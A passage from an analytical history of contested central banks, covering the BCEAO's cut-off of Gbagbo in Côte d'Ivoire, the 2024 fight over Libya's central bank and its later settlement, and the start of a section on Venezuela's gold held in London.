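Hadi could replace the governor of Yemen's central bank himself, but an Ivorian president could not do the same at the BCEAO, because seven other heads of state also had a say. A claimant who took over the finance ministry in Abidjan gained at most one country's seat on the council. However, Côte d'Ivoire had the privilege of proposing the governor for the term then running. Philippe-Henri Dacoury-Tabley, an Ivorian and an ally of Gbagbo, had held the post since 2008.

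The bank's legal structure thus protected it well against a takeover by one member, but its buildings were physically exposed. It had a main branch in each country and 15 smaller branches. The branches in Côte d'Ivoire held banknotes and employed Ivorian staff who lived within reach of the Ivorian army. WAEMU's rules made the premises inviolable, but the union had no troops of its own to guard them.

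### The ministers' decision of 23 December

The Council of Ministers met in Bissau, Guinea-Bissau, on the day of the General Assembly's vote. In a communiqué that the BCEAO (2018) reproduces in a quarterly bulletin, the ministers noted that the UN, the African Union and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a wider regional bloc, had recognised Ouattara as the legitimately elected president. They did not examine the election themselves.

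The ministers then told the BCEAO to let only representatives duly appointed by the "legitimate government" make transactions on Côte d'Ivoire's accounts. Only those representatives could act for the country in the union's affairs. The ministers also instructed the BCEAO and every commercial bank in the union to take whatever protective steps these rules required. The decision gave Ouattara's side signing authority, though it named no signatories.

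The BBC reported that the decision would make it extremely difficult for Gbagbo to pay soldiers and civil servants the following month. On 24 December, West African leaders held an emergency summit in Abuja and threatened to remove him by force. ECOWAS (2010) lists the presidents of Benin, Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau among those present, so three of the countries that had just cut off Gbagbo's money also joined in threatening force.

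Gbagbo declared the decision illegal, according to Security Council Report's *Côte d'Ivoire*, a chronology of events. His camp's main argument was that the highest Ivorian court on elections had proclaimed him president under the constitution, and foreign finance ministers had no power to overrule it. If they had that power, his camp argued, a country that joined a monetary union would be giving its neighbours a veto over its elections.

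The ministers had a good answer to the narrower point about the accounts, because they only had to decide whose orders their jointly owned bank should follow, not who was president of Côte d'Ivoire for every purpose. The treaty put them in charge of that bank, and an Ivorian court could not give it instructions on behalf of the other seven members. The wider worry remains that the same power would let seven governments cut off an elected president they disliked. In this case the UN's certification made such an abuse less likely, because the officials behind it had checked the count and had no stake in the currency union.

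### A month of payments after the cut-off

Before the decision could stop a payment, Ouattara's government had to name its signatories, the central bank's headquarters in Dakar had to send the names to the Abidjan branch, and the staff there had to turn away treasury officials they knew well. Those officials still worked in their usual offices, and the soldiers outside took orders from Gbagbo.

Money kept flowing to Gbagbo. Patrick Achi, Ouattara's acting finance minister, told the AP that Gbagbo had withdrawn 57 billion CFA francs, about $120 million, before the governor lost his post. Sources within the union put the payments at more than 80 billion, according to Afrik-News' *Ivory Coast*, and other reports gave figures as high as 100 billion. Achi's figure is the lowest, even though he had good reason to make the withdrawals look serious.

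Wages mainly determined how long such sums would last. The army and the rest of the public sector cost about $100 million a month, according to IOL's *Ivorian rivals grapple over bank*, a Reuters report. At Achi's exchange rate, the lowest estimate would have covered this for about five weeks and the highest for about nine. Gbagbo paid civil servants for December and January, according to Fox News' *Banks close amid political crisis in Ivory Coast*, but he also had tax and customs revenue.

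Afrik-News reported that Ouattara accused the governor, Dacoury-Tabley, of failing to follow the ministers' decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2011/71/CFSP* (2011) imposed sanctions on Dacoury-Tabley and Denis N'Gbé, the bank's national director for Côte d'Ivoire, on 31 January. The Council accused both men of refusing to recognise the elected president, and Dacoury-Tabley of helping to fund Gbagbo. The decision still described Dacoury-Tabley as governor, although he had resigned nine days earlier.

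Dacoury-Tabley said that he had faced an impossible task because Gbagbo's government still ran the whole administration, including the treasury, customs and tax offices, and the bank's staff worked in a "hostile climate". Afrik-News also cited reports that Gbagbo's supporters were constantly threatening the staff. The governor said he had regularly reported these difficulties to the union, hoping for new instructions and support, but had received none.

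The union's records partly contradict him. The ministers reviewed the matter in Bamako, Mali, on 7 January, with Dacoury-Tabley present. According to the communiqué in BCEAO's *Note d'information* (2011), they gave the bank the guidance and instructions it needed to carry out the December decision. The communiqué does not disclose what these were, so they may not have helped against armed men. The ministers had also congratulated the governor in December on his handling of the crisis, which suggests they had not yet lost confidence in him.

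Events after Governor Dacoury-Tabley left are better evidence of whether he could have stopped the payments. Within three days the bank refused to release money for Ivorian pensions, although the soldiers and the branch staff were the same as before. The bank could therefore have refused earlier, and the governor's attitude had mattered. However, Gbagbo responded by sending troops to seize the branch, so Dacoury-Tabley had been right about the danger. He might have stopped the payments in December, but probably only by provoking the seizure a month earlier.

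### The governor's resignation

The heads of state met in Bamako on 22 January. Guillaume Soro, Ouattara's prime minister, attended for Côte d'Ivoire, so the union was already applying its decision on who could represent the country. After hearing the governor's account, the heads of state expressed concern that the bank had not effectively applied the December decision. They "took note" of his resignation and congratulated him on his work.

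Despite the polite wording, the heads of state had dismissed Dacoury-Tabley. He had spent 35 years at the bank, and said he was deeply saddened for the institution and that the leaders could have made a much better decision. His deputy, Jean-Baptiste Compaoré, became acting governor, and the heads of state invited Ouattara to propose someone to serve the rest of Côte d'Ivoire's term. Soro was pleased that the country could still choose the candidate.

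Gbagbo's government rejected the "forced resignation". It had lost its ally at the head of the bank and the country's right to propose his successor. People close to Gbagbo talked about leaving the union, and a few weeks earlier about a separate currency. Leaving would have freed Gbagbo from the ministers' instructions, but it would not have given him the account balances, because they were debts owed by the regional central bank in Dakar.

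The heads of state also asked the "legitimate" Ivorian authorities to keep the BCEAO's staff and buildings safe. This was consistent with the union's recognition of that government, but those authorities were under blockade in a hotel, and only the rival government had soldiers near the bank.

### Gbagbo seizes the branches

On Tuesday 25 January, Gbagbo's finance minister, Désiré Dallo, announced on state television that the government was taking over the BCEAO's offices in Côte d'Ivoire. The order was meant to get the pensions paid. It requisitioned the bank's national managers and its "Ivorian personnel", according to Central Banking's *Gbagbo says he has taken control of central bank offices*. They were to answer to local officials instead of the bank's headquarters in Dakar.

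Ouattara called the order "null and void" and threatened anyone who helped carry it out with sanctions and prosecution (AP, *Ivory Coast leader orders seizure of regional bank*, 2011). Clerks at the Abidjan branch therefore risked prosecution if they went to work, but staying at home could bring trouble with Gbagbo's soldiers.

On 26 January soldiers and military police surrounded the branch. Ouattara announced the closure of all the bank's Ivorian offices, and the acting governor also ordered it. Gbagbo's officials still paid pensioners through the central bank that day, according to IOL. The AP could not confirm local newspaper reports that someone had opened the safes and taken the cash.

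Gbagbo's side had ordered employees to come in the next day, but the branch's computer links to the outside were down. The head office in Dakar had shut off the electronic system that handled international transfers. Gbagbo now held the building, whatever notes were in it and the staff who obeyed him, but he could not use them to send valid orders to the rest of the bank.

The seizure seems to have brought Gbagbo little cash. Achi said that the premises held no significant amount, and diplomats thought that the local stock was small compared with what Gbagbo needed. But the seizure had some practical effect, since some business evidently continued at the occupied branches. On 1 February the union's ministers condemned "illegal and fraudulent" operations there.

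Gbagbo also tried to turn the local offices into a national central bank. The Houthis managed something similar in Yemen, where they had held the bank's headquarters, archives and experienced staff from the start. Gbagbo had only a branch of a larger bank, whose headquarters issued the currency from another country and worked against him.

### How the commercial banks came to close

Because of the shutdown, Ivorian commercial banks could no longer settle with one another through the BCEAO. If an importer wrote a cheque for 10 million CFA francs to a supplier who used another Abidjan bank, the supplier's bank had only the cheque and a claim on the importer's bank. The banks had to clear each cheque by hand.

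Ivorian banks also lost their usual source of banknotes just as worried customers wanted more of them. The BCEAO reported that the banks' balances with it had already fallen by 138 billion CFA francs in the last quarter of 2010. Part of that drop was normal, because people withdraw more cash at the end of the year, but it left the banks with less to draw on when the BCEAO's branches closed.

Early in February the BCEAO threatened criminal proceedings against any bank that continued to work with the seized branches. If a bank obeyed the BCEAO, it could not serve its Ivorian customers properly and might anger Gbagbo's armed government. If it obeyed Gbagbo, it risked prosecution and the loss of its access to the currency union. Closing was the safest choice left, much as refusing to pay was for Wells Fargo in 1949. But closing also stops payments to customers who have nothing to do with the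 dispute.

BICICI, a subsidiary of France's BNP Paribas, suspended operations on 14 February, and Citibank closed the same day. BICICI said it could no longer guarantee enough legal and financial security for its clients or physical security for its employees. According to the AP report *Ivory Coast's Gbagbo seizes 4 international banks*, published by Fox News, nine banks had closed by 18 February. They included Société Générale's subsidiary, the country's largest financial institution, with 47 branches and 230,000 clients.

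Gbagbo's government replied with a decree taking over the local operations of BNP Paribas, Société Générale, Citibank and Standard Chartered. Its spokesman said the banks had closed without the three months' notice required by Ivorian law. Almost all civil servants had accounts at these four banks, and the government said it would nationalise the banks to pay February's wages. The next day the head offices were still shut, with soldiers and police outside the two French ones.

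The seizures had also affected the bank regulator. The WAEMU Banking Commission is based in Abidjan, but on 21 February it had to meet in Dakar. According to the Commission Bancaire de l'UMOA (2011), people had occupied its offices and taken equipment and documents, and there were plans for a new body to exercise some of its powers. The commission reminded banks that union law obliged them to follow the decisions of the ministers and the BCEAO. It also deplored that depositors could not freely use their money.

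### Cocoa, bonds and wages

Ouattara targeted Gbagbo's income as well as his bank account. In the week of the seizure, he ordered a one-month halt to cocoa exports, the source of much of Gbagbo's remaining revenue. Most of the large international exporters complied. Côte d'Ivoire grows about a third of the world's cocoa, and prices rose to their highest level in a year.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2011/18/CFSP* (2011) froze the assets of Gbagbo and his ministers from 14 January and forbade anyone to make funds available to them, even indirectly. European sanctions also covered the ports, and exporters told Reuters that shipments were being delayed because EU-registered ships were barred from new business there. Ouattara was besieged in a hotel, but his cocoa order had more effect than most decrees issued in such circumstances because exporters who ignored it risked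 trouble in their main markets.

Côte d'Ivoire defaulted on its international bonds early in the dispute. An interest payment of about $29 million on $2.3 billion of bonds fell due on 31 December and was still unpaid when the 30-day grace period ended. The dispute made it hard for either government to pay. Gbagbo collected most of the taxes but had lost the right to sign for the state's accounts, while Ouattara had that right but did not control the tax offices that funded them.

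A larger default took place within the region. The Ivorian treasury had relied on very short loans, selling 459.5 billion CFA francs of treasury bills in the last quarter of 2010. Seven of the 13 issues ran for only a month, so the treasury constantly needed new lenders to repay the old ones. By the end of January, it had failed to repay 176.4 billion CFA francs of matured bills, according to the BCEAO. At Achi's exchange rate, that is about $370 million, more than twelve times the missed bond payment. Banks in the union had bought many of these bills, so part of the loss fell on institutions that held ordinary people's savings.

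Wages were harder to stop. Gbagbo's budget minister promised in February that other banks would pay public salaries if BICICI could not. The US ambassador, Phillip Carter, said that Gbagbo was sending armed men to businesses to demand taxes in cash, a method that would let his government raise revenue without a bank account. Joseph Lake, of the Economist Intelligence Unit, thought that the country had enough assets to pay the salaries but not enough banknotes.

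### Whether the cut-off removed Gbagbo

Ouattara's camp expected the financial pressure to bring Gbagbo down. He would run out of money for wages, soldiers and civil servants would desert him in large numbers, and there would be no need for an ECOWAS invasion or any other major military campaign. Many diplomats and analysts also expected civil servants to desert him.

The shortage of money was real, because the queues outside banks, the seizure of four private banks and the collection of taxes at gunpoint are hard to explain otherwise. Gbagbo's ministers denied it. His communications minister said on 18 February that the country had no liquidity problem and that all its problems were political. But the government had just sent soldiers to commercial banks in the hope of paying its staff, which suggests that it had little money elsewhere.

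The defections did not come when the theory predicted. Fox News reported that the army still backed Gbagbo in mid-February, eight weeks after the decision on signatures and three weeks after the BCEAO closed its branches. He had paid December's and January's wages, partly with money that the bank should not have released. The financial squeeze had therefore been fully in force for less than a month, and the report cannot show what effect a longer squeeze would have had.

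The war then cut the experiment short. In late March, forces loyal to Ouattara, many of them former northern rebels, advanced rapidly south through most of the territory Gbagbo still held. They captured Yamoussoukro, the official capital, on 30 March and reached Abidjan the next day. Gbagbo's army chief, General Philippe Mangou, took refuge at the South African ambassador's residence, and many soldiers and police officers abandoned their posts.

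These desertions are the best evidence that the financial pressure worked. Gbagbo's forces gave up much of the country in a few days, and unpaid or poorly supplied troops are less likely to fight. But soldiers also desert when a stronger force is approaching, whether or not they have been paid. Because the cash shortage and the offensive came at the same time, nobody can say with confidence how many men left because they weren't paid. The troops and militias who mattered most at the end stayed with Gbagbo and held parts of Abidjan, including the area around his residence, for more than a week.

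Foreign firepower helped break that resistance. On 30 March the UN Security Council had urged the UN mission to use all necessary means to protect civilians, including by preventing the use of heavy weapons. UN and French helicopters fired on Gbagbo's heavy weapons and bases on 4 April and again on 10 April. On 11 April, with French armoured vehicles in the city, Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo at his residence, 109 days after the ministers had given Ouattara the sole right to sign.

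The cut-off did not remove Gbagbo by itself. It probably weakened his forces and so shortened the final campaign, though how much it contributed is impossible to measure. In Panama, too, losing the deposits abroad had not been enough to bring Noriega down. The Ivorian case is somewhat stronger evidence that financial pressure works, because Gbagbo fell within months and his army had begun to disintegrate.

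It is unclear whether an immediate cut-off would have worked without a war. If Gbagbo had lost the $120 million or more that he drew after 23 December, he would have had trouble paying January's wages and perhaps December's. Ouattara's supporters could reasonably say that the governor gave Gbagbo an extra month. But Gbagbo would still have had the customs offices, cash from businesses and armed men to collect it. An earlier cut-off would also have made the banks collapse sooner, with the same harm to people who had no say in the dispute.

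### The harm to ordinary people

Hundreds of people queued in Abidjan in February to withdraw their savings before the cash ran out. In a memorandum of October 2011, published in the IMF's *Côte d'Ivoire* (2011), Ouattara's own government wrote that most banks had closed for three months. It also described economic sanctions, fighting with heavy weapons, mass displacement and difficulty obtaining medicines. According to the BCEAO (2017), almost all private companies also closed for a time, and the ports and airports stopped operating.

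Much of this suffering came from the violence rather than the bank closures. Investigators had counted 173 deaths by 23 December and at least 260 by late January, and about 3,000 people had died by the end of the crisis. Human Rights Watch reported in January that forces and militias loyal to Gbagbo were systematically killing and raping Ouattara's supporters. At the end of March, hundreds of civilians died in the western town of Duékoué as Ouattara's forces captured it. The trouble with medicines had several possible causes, including the port sanctions, the bank closures and the fighting, and the government's memorandum does not separate their effects.

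The two sides blamed each other for the closure of the banks. Gbagbo's communications minister called it part of an international effort to "suffocate" the country. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 100797*, the French member of parliament Christian Ménard also described Ouattara's policy as financial suffocation and asked how it would affect French businesses. The French government answered in August that Gbagbo's supporters had caused the collapse by taking the central bank's national offices hostage.

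The French answer is right that the seizure came first and that the BCEAO could hardly leave occupied branches connected to its payment system. Letting armed men send orders from Abidjan would have endangered deposits in all eight countries. But the bank and Ouattara's government chose to close everything, knowing the consequences. Achi said at the time that commercial banks could not operate if the central bank stayed closed, and that economic activity would be paralysed. Gbagbo therefore bears most, but not all, of the responsibility for the harm to depositors.

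A narrower measure might have spared some people hardship. The European Union's freeze allowed exceptions for food, rent, medicines and other basic expenses, so a minister under sanctions could ask to draw living costs from his frozen account. The monetary union's communiqués set out no comparable exception for a nurse's salary or a pharmacy's import bill. Such payments would have been difficult to arrange through branches under guard, and Gbagbo would have benefited from any wages somebody else paid. Still, on 21 February, nearly four weeks after the branches closed, the Banking Commission called for a way to restore orderly payments.

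The dispute also hurt farmers and neighbouring countries. Cocoa piled up in humid warehouses, where it could spoil, and exporters stopped taking new beans. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger stood to lose sales of cattle, poultry and onions to Côte d'Ivoire, and the halt in road and rail traffic held up their supplies of manufactured goods and building materials. The BCEAO had expected the Ivorian economy to grow by 4 per cent in 2011 but now warned that it might shrink.

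On 1 April, with Ouattara's troops in Abidjan, the ministers asked the BCEAO to prepare an orderly restart of Ivorian banking. The bank began reopening its branches on 27 April, sixteen days after Gbagbo's capture. France provided €350 million in exceptional support to the new government. The fighting and closures had kept the bank's national auditor from finishing work on the Ivorian books for 2010. In June 2011, according to the BCEAO, its main auditor declined to give an opinion on 262 billion CFA francs of assets and 306 billion of liabilities in Côte d'Ivoire. The lack of an opinion did not mean the money was missing. The bank was still working out what it had lost while its branches were closed.

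## Codes and staff: the struggle over Libya's central bank

Gbagbo's soldiers could seize only branches in Abidjan, because the bank's headquarters was in Senegal. In August 2024, a new board took over the headquarters of Libya's central bank in Tripoli. The board had a decree from the Presidential Council, which acts collectively as head of state, and the government's armed forces helped it enter the building. The bank carried out no transactions for more than a week. The board then restored domestic payments, but foreign banks reportedly still refused to deal with it.

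### One recognised bank and an eastern branch

Libya has had rival governments in Tripoli and in the east since 2014, three years after an uprising overthrew Muammar Gaddafi. The central bank split along the same lines, according to Arise News' *Libya’s Presidential Council replaces central bank governor*. The headquarters in Tripoli kept its international recognition, while a parallel branch in Benghazi sided with Khalifa Haftar, the military commander who dominates the east. Reuters (2024) reported that only the bank in Tripoli could receive the country's oil revenue with international approval.

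The eastern branch could still pay people in dinars. It could credit the accounts of eastern officials in its own books, and from 2016 it issued its own banknotes, printed by Goznak, a Russian state company. In May 2020 Malta announced that it had seized a shipment of these notes with a face value of about $1.1 billion. The US State Department called them counterfeit and described the bank in Tripoli as Libya's only legitimate central bank.

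The notes circulated in the east despite that judgment. A shopkeeper in Benghazi could accept one as long as other people would too. But a foreign company selling wheat to Libya wanted dollars, and the dollars from oil sales went to Tripoli. The eastern branch could therefore increase the supply of dinars, but not the supply of foreign currency that people wanted to buy with them.

Sadiq al-Kabir had governed the bank in Tripoli since October 2011. The House of Representatives, the eastern-based parliament, had once named an economist, Mohamed al-Shukri, to replace him, but nobody carried out the decision. Kabir kept the headquarters, and foreign banks kept dealing with him. In August 2023 he and his deputy from the east announced that the two parts of the bank had reunited, although news agencies still described the bank as divided a year later.

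By then the prime minister in Tripoli, Abdulhamid al-Dbeibah, had turned against Kabir and wanted him out, while the eastern authorities who had once tried to replace Kabir now defended him. Kabir's critics objected to how he managed oil revenue and the state budget, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Libya central bank suspends operations after employee kidnapped* (2024). He had great power over both governments because all their spending went through the bank.

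### How a payment leaves the bank

Suppose an importer in the port of Misrata owes $1 million to an Indian manufacturer of medicines. The importer pays dinars to a commercial bank, which buys the dollars from the central bank. At the central bank, one employee enters the payment and another approves it with a separate code. The central bank then sends an instruction over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. The instruction goes to a correspondent bank, a foreign bank that holds dollars and makes payments for the central bank. The correspondent takes $1 million from the central bank's balance and sends it to the manufacturer's bank.

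Paying a teacher's salary requires only the domestic part of this process, since the central bank can change the balances in its own ledgers. Whoever takes over the building needs the codes, and people who know how to use them, before they can pay anybody. To pay someone abroad, they also need a correspondent bank willing to act on their message. A valid code shows that the message came from the central bank's system, but not that the sender was entitled to use that system. Wells Fargo had much the same problem in 1949, when the cable from Shanghai carried the Bank of China's old test key.

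### The abduction of 18 August

Armed men besieged the headquarters about a week before the abduction, according to DW's *Libya central bank halts operations over employee abduction* (2024). On 12 August the US special envoy, Richard Norland, called the attempts to oust Kabir unacceptable and warned that replacing him by force could cut Libya off from international financial markets. Foreign banks therefore knew the American position two weeks before anyone took the building.

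On Sunday 18 August, unidentified men abducted Musab Msallem, the head of the bank's information technology department. The bank said it would suspend all operations until he was free, and that other executives had received threats. The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, reported that the kidnappers had gone to the home of an official with the passwords to the payment systems. It dated the abduction to 16 August, but the bank said it happened on the 18th.

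The men who took Msallem may have wanted his passwords or only to frighten Kabir. The shutdown was a sensible response either way, because it gave them less chance of using any passwords he revealed and put pressure on everyone in Tripoli who depended on the bank. Msallem returned safely the next day. The Central Bank of Libya (2024) reported that Kabir then met his department heads to discuss restoring the systems.

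Late on 18 August the Presidential Council dismissed Kabir and named Shukri in his place, according to TRT Afrika's *Libya's powerful central bank governor al-Kabir sacked* (2024). Under the UN-brokered Libyan Political Agreement of 2015, the House of Representatives was to choose the governor in consultation with the High Council of State, a second chamber in Tripoli, so Kabir had a strong legal objection. The Presidential Council had at least picked someone the House had once chosen, but Shukri refused the post.

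For the next few days Kabir had the building, the specialists, the codes and the trust of foreign banks, which was nearly everything he needed to run the bank, while the Presidential Council had only its decree. He also had armed protection from the Special Deterrence Force, a Tripoli group known as Rada. It guarded the headquarters, and its commander called the decree worthless, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Tensions continue in Tripoli amid CBL crisis* (2024). On 21 August militias gathered nearby, and the bank gave most of its staff the day off to avoid bloodshed.

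### A building without its staff

The Presidential Council's handover committee arrived on the morning of 25 August to find the doors closed, the employees gone and key operations shut down, according to Libya Security Monitor's *PC-appointed board takes over CBL HQ amid condemnations* (2024). The committee forced its way in without a clash, and the new board was in the building later that day. Shukri would not serve, so Abdel Fattah Ghaffar, whom the Council had named deputy governor, led the board. Menas Associates' *Escalating CBL crisis disrupts Libya’s financial stability* (2024) dates the takeover to 26 August and describes Ghaffar as a close ally of Dbeibah, whose interior ministry forces supported the operation.

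Kabir's rivals now held the bank's premises but could not run the bank. BitKE's *Governor and Officials of the Central Bank of Libya Flee Country* relays a Bloomberg report that the new team found it lacked the passwords needed to keep payments flowing. Kabir and other senior officials soon left the country. He told the Financial Times that militias were threatening employees, and sometimes abducting their children and relatives, to make them go to work. If so, the new board's supporters understood that they needed the staff as much as the building.

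The two sides also split control of the bank's public channels, with Kabir keeping the website and the new board the Facebook page, according to Reuters' *Libya central bank showdown risks spiralling into wider crisis* (2024). On 27 August Ghaffar held a press conference at the headquarters. The same day, a statement in the bank's name suspended operations again and told employees to stay away until further notice. The next day the bank was complaining that armed groups were still trying to break in, according to Central Banking's *Libya’s central bank suspends operations as crisis worsens*. These statements presumably came from Kabir's side, since his rivals were already inside.

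Several commercial banks soon stopped selling foreign currency, accepting cheques for deposit and making transfers within Libya or abroad, according to Libya Update's *Libyan banks announce service suspensions amid central bank related developments*. They also stopped processing letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a foreign seller once the goods have been shipped. On 2 September the new board announced that business was back to normal, but Reuters reported the same day that the central bank had made no transactions for over a week.

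Accounts differ about who had which code. The analyst Mr Ben Sassi said in The National's *How Libya’s unfolding central bank feud could escalate tension* (2024) that Kabir alone had the access code to the whole system, so only he could approve payments. Al Majalla's *Banks not bullets* mentions a report that the new board had obtained the SWIFT codes. Both accounts could be partly right, because different people may administer a system, approve payments and send messages abroad. But Kabir's code cannot have been indispensable for long, because by 12 September he was in Istanbul and said himself that the new board controlled the domestic payments system.

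That admission is credible because it weakened his own case. It also suggests that the missing codes delayed the new board by a couple of weeks at most. Specialists with access to the servers may be able to reset passwords, and a board backed by soldiers can pressure them to do so. Neither method would work on a bank in New York or London.

### The foreign banks' refusal

In Reuters' *Libya still cut off from foreign banks, ousted central banker says* (2024), Kabir said that more than 30 large international institutions had suspended all transactions with the bank. But on 15 September the new management's director of compliance, Asim al-Hajjaji, told an Italian news agency that the bank had re-established ties with international banks, according to The North Africa Post's *Libya*.

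Kabir wanted to show that Libya needed him back, and Hajjaji wanted to show that it did not, so Kabir's figure of 30 is uncertain, but some kind of halt is likely. Al Majalla also wrote that the bank's foreign relationships were unlikely to return to normal without an internationally agreed settlement, although the new board might be able to pay most public employees. When the UN mission welcomed the eventual settlement, it said that competent leadership was essential to restoring the bank's credibility in the global financial system.

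The foreign correspondent banks seem to have stopped because they did not know whose orders were safe to follow. Any doubt about whether Ghaffar's appointment was lawful exposed them to the risk of paying twice, so they did not need to settle the question themselves. Norland's warning gave them another reason for caution. Sanctions did not prevent them from releasing the money, since the UN had frozen Libya's sovereign wealth fund in 2011 but the central bank was free to use its reserves.

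Their caution did not enable Kabir to make payments himself. He had relationships with foreign bankers and perhaps some of the codes, but he no longer had the ledgers, servers or staff in Tripoli. He said the banks had suspended all transactions, and did not claim that they still took orders from him in Istanbul. By mid-September, he could not pay anyone in Libya or abroad, while the new board could pay a teacher in Tripoli but probably not a manufacturer in India.

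### The oil closures

The eastern authorities could also cut oil production, because most of Libya's oil lies in areas that Haftar's forces control. On 26 August, the eastern government announced that it was closing oil fields and ports in retaliation for the attempt to replace Kabir. The National Oil Corporation reported that output fell from about 959,000 barrels a day on 26 August to about 591,000 on 28 August. At roughly $80 a barrel, the difference was worth about $29 million a day.

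Output had been about 1.28 million barrels a day on 20 July, so it had fallen by more than half in less than six weeks. The central bank dispute caused only part of the fall. A separate closure at Sharara, one of the country's largest fields, had reduced production earlier in August.

The closures make it hard to tell how much the foreign banks' refusal mattered. Oil brings in most of the dollars that the central bank sells to importers. Even if every correspondent bank had accepted Ghaffar's signature, he would have been spending reserves without replacing them. The board could have kept creating dinars to pay salaries, but people would have spent many of them on imports, and the dinar would have lost value as dollars became scarce.

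Armed groups also affected the outcome. Kabir kept the building while Rada guarded it and lost it when his rivals could enter without a fight. UNSMIL (2024), the UN mission in Libya, warned on 22 August that forces were mobilising in the capital, and a longer standoff could have led to a battle for the city. Libya is good evidence that seizing a headquarters does not give a claimant a working central bank. But because the leaders in Tripoli had several reasons to compromise, it is weaker evidence that lacking a working bank is enough to make a claimant give way.

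### The agreement of September 2024

The UN mission brought the two chambers together at its Tripoli headquarters on 2 and 3 September. They reached an understanding on how to appoint a governor and board and asked for five more days to finish, according to UNSMIL's *Statement on the Preliminary Outcomes of the Consultations* (2024). On 12 September the mission reported progress on the rules for an interim period but regretted that there was still no final agreement.

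Representatives of the chambers signed an agreement on 26 September. It returned to the 2015 procedure, under which the House of Representatives appoints the governor in consultation with the High Council of State. But Mohamed Takala and Khaled al-Meshri each claimed to lead the High Council after an election on 6 August in which a single vote separated them. Both told the UN mission that they approved of the nominees, as The New Arab's *Libya gets new central bank chief under UN-backed deal* reported, so the negotiators did not have to settle which man led the council.

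The nominees were Naji Issa for governor and Marai al-Barasi for deputy governor. According to UNSMIL, the High Council confirmed its agreement on 29 September with 112 members' signatures, and the House endorsed the pair unanimously the next day with 108 members present. The oil closures ended on 3 October.

Neither side in the August dispute got its own governor, since Kabir did not return and Ghaffar had to hand over to Issa. But the Presidential Council's chairman, Mohammed al-Menfi, told Issa to respect the legal authority of the board the Council had appointed until a new one was agreed, according to Libyan Express' *Al-Menfi to New CBL Governor*. On 9 October the UN Security Council called on the Libyans to appoint a board, as the agreement required, and to work towards a single state budget.

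Under the agreement, both chambers accepted Issa as governor, whereas neither Kabir nor Ghaffar had the backing of both. A foreign correspondent bank that followed Issa's orders therefore ran little risk that a rival governor would demand the same money again.

### The settlement in 2025 and 2026

Foreign institutions still had doubts about where the money went. After a meeting in Tunis in December 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York threatened to suspend dealings with the central bank and the state-owned Libyan Foreign Bank, according to an opinion article, AGBI's *Fed crackdown puts Libya’s economic future in jeopardy* (2025). The New York Fed wanted an independent firm to check all dollar transactions by the two banks, the only ones in Libya with access to dollars. The agreement on a governor had settled whose orders to follow, but a correspondent bank can also refuse a valid order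 if it suspects that the money will go to criminals.

Issa had trouble controlling money that did not pass through the bank. In letters to Dbeibah that leaked to the Libyan press, he complained that importers were financing trade outside the formal banking system and warned that this could isolate Libya financially. Middle East Online's *Libya risks financial isolation without urgent import reforms* adds that sharp disputes over the bank's management continued in 2025 and further damaged confidence in the bank.

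The bank nevertheless kept one governor, and there was some progress on the budget. In July 2026 Issa and the Presidential Council's deputy chairman discussed how to carry out a "Unified Financial Agreement". In October Domat interviewed Issa about the first unified budget since 2013 (*Naji Mohamed Issa Belqasem*, 2026).

In August, before the interview appeared, Issa sent his resignation to both chambers, saying only that the reasons were sensitive, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Libya's Central Bank Governor Submits Resignation* (2026). The finance committee of the House of Representatives rejected it on 12 August. Four days later Takala, the head of the High Council of State, rejected it too and asked him to keep public spending under control.

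On 22 October the leadership of the House provisionally accepted the resignation after all and made Fawzi Abu Khzam, a member of the bank's board, acting governor. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic (2026), the bank announced that the High Council supported the choice and that members of both chambers had attended the handover. But within days Sputnik Arabic reported that the two chambers disagreed over whether they had agreed on the appointment and whether it was lawful.

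The House went ahead on 2 November, when 78 of the 90 members present voted to accept Issa's resignation and appoint Abu Khzam permanently, according to Xinhua's *Libya's House of Representatives officially appoints new central bank chief* (2026). Abu Khzam took the oath on 4 November, and the handover was complete on 8 November. The outgoing governor took part this time, so his successor did not have to force entry to an empty building and search for the passwords.

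The 2024 settlement lasted two years and through one change of governor, but the second appointment had less clear support than the first. Experts quoted in King (2026), *Libya’s new central bank governor faces uphill battle*, warned on 13 November that the new governor was inheriting a politically compromised institution. If the High Council rejected Abu Khzam outright, foreign banks would again have to ask whether it was safe to follow his orders, even though he has the building, the staff and the codes.

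## Custody abroad: Venezuela's gold in London

The new board in Tripoli soon got domestic payments running again. In Venezuela, Nicolás Maduro's government controlled the central bank's headquarters, staff and systems for years but could not sell the bank's gold in London. The Bank of England, Britain's central bank, holds about 31 tonnes of it. Juan Guaidó's side won most of the rounds in the English courts, but the gold stayed in London.

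### What the Bank of England holds

Thirty-one tonnes of gold is about a million troy ounces, or some 2,500 standard London bars. In *Deutsche Bank v Venezuela* (2022), Mrs Justice Cockerill of the High Court of England and Wales described it as roughly half of Venezuela's gold reserves. The Bank of England holds the bars as custodian and does not own them.

Suppose Venezuela wanted to sell one tonne of gold to another central bank that also kept gold in London. The bars could stay in the vault. The Bank of England would change its records to show the new owner, and the buyer would pay dollars into an account Venezuela chose. A sale can be quick, but only if the Bank accepts the order.

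Neither Venezuelan claimant could use force in London, so each had to persuade the Bank of England, or the judges whose orders bind it. Maduro therefore lost most of the advantage of ruling the country, and Guaidó gained a chance he did not have in Caracas. British ministers also had a large say, because their decision about whom to recognise binds English judges.

The risk of paying twice is also greater with gold than with dollars. If the Bank had released the bars to the wrong board in 2020 and a judge had ordered it to replace them in 2026, it would have had to buy them at the 2026 price.

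The price of gold has roughly doubled since the second half of 2020, from about $1,950 an ounce to about $4,070 on 29 October 2026. *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (Martinez, 2026) valued the gold held there at roughly $4 billion. The UK Supreme Court had earlier put the disputed reserves at nearly $1 billion on its page about the appeal in November 2020, and at about $1.95 billion in its judgment a year later. The higher figure is close to the value of a million ounces at the 2020 price. The lower figure is about half of that, so it probably covers only part of the gold.

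### The refusal of 2018 and the two boards

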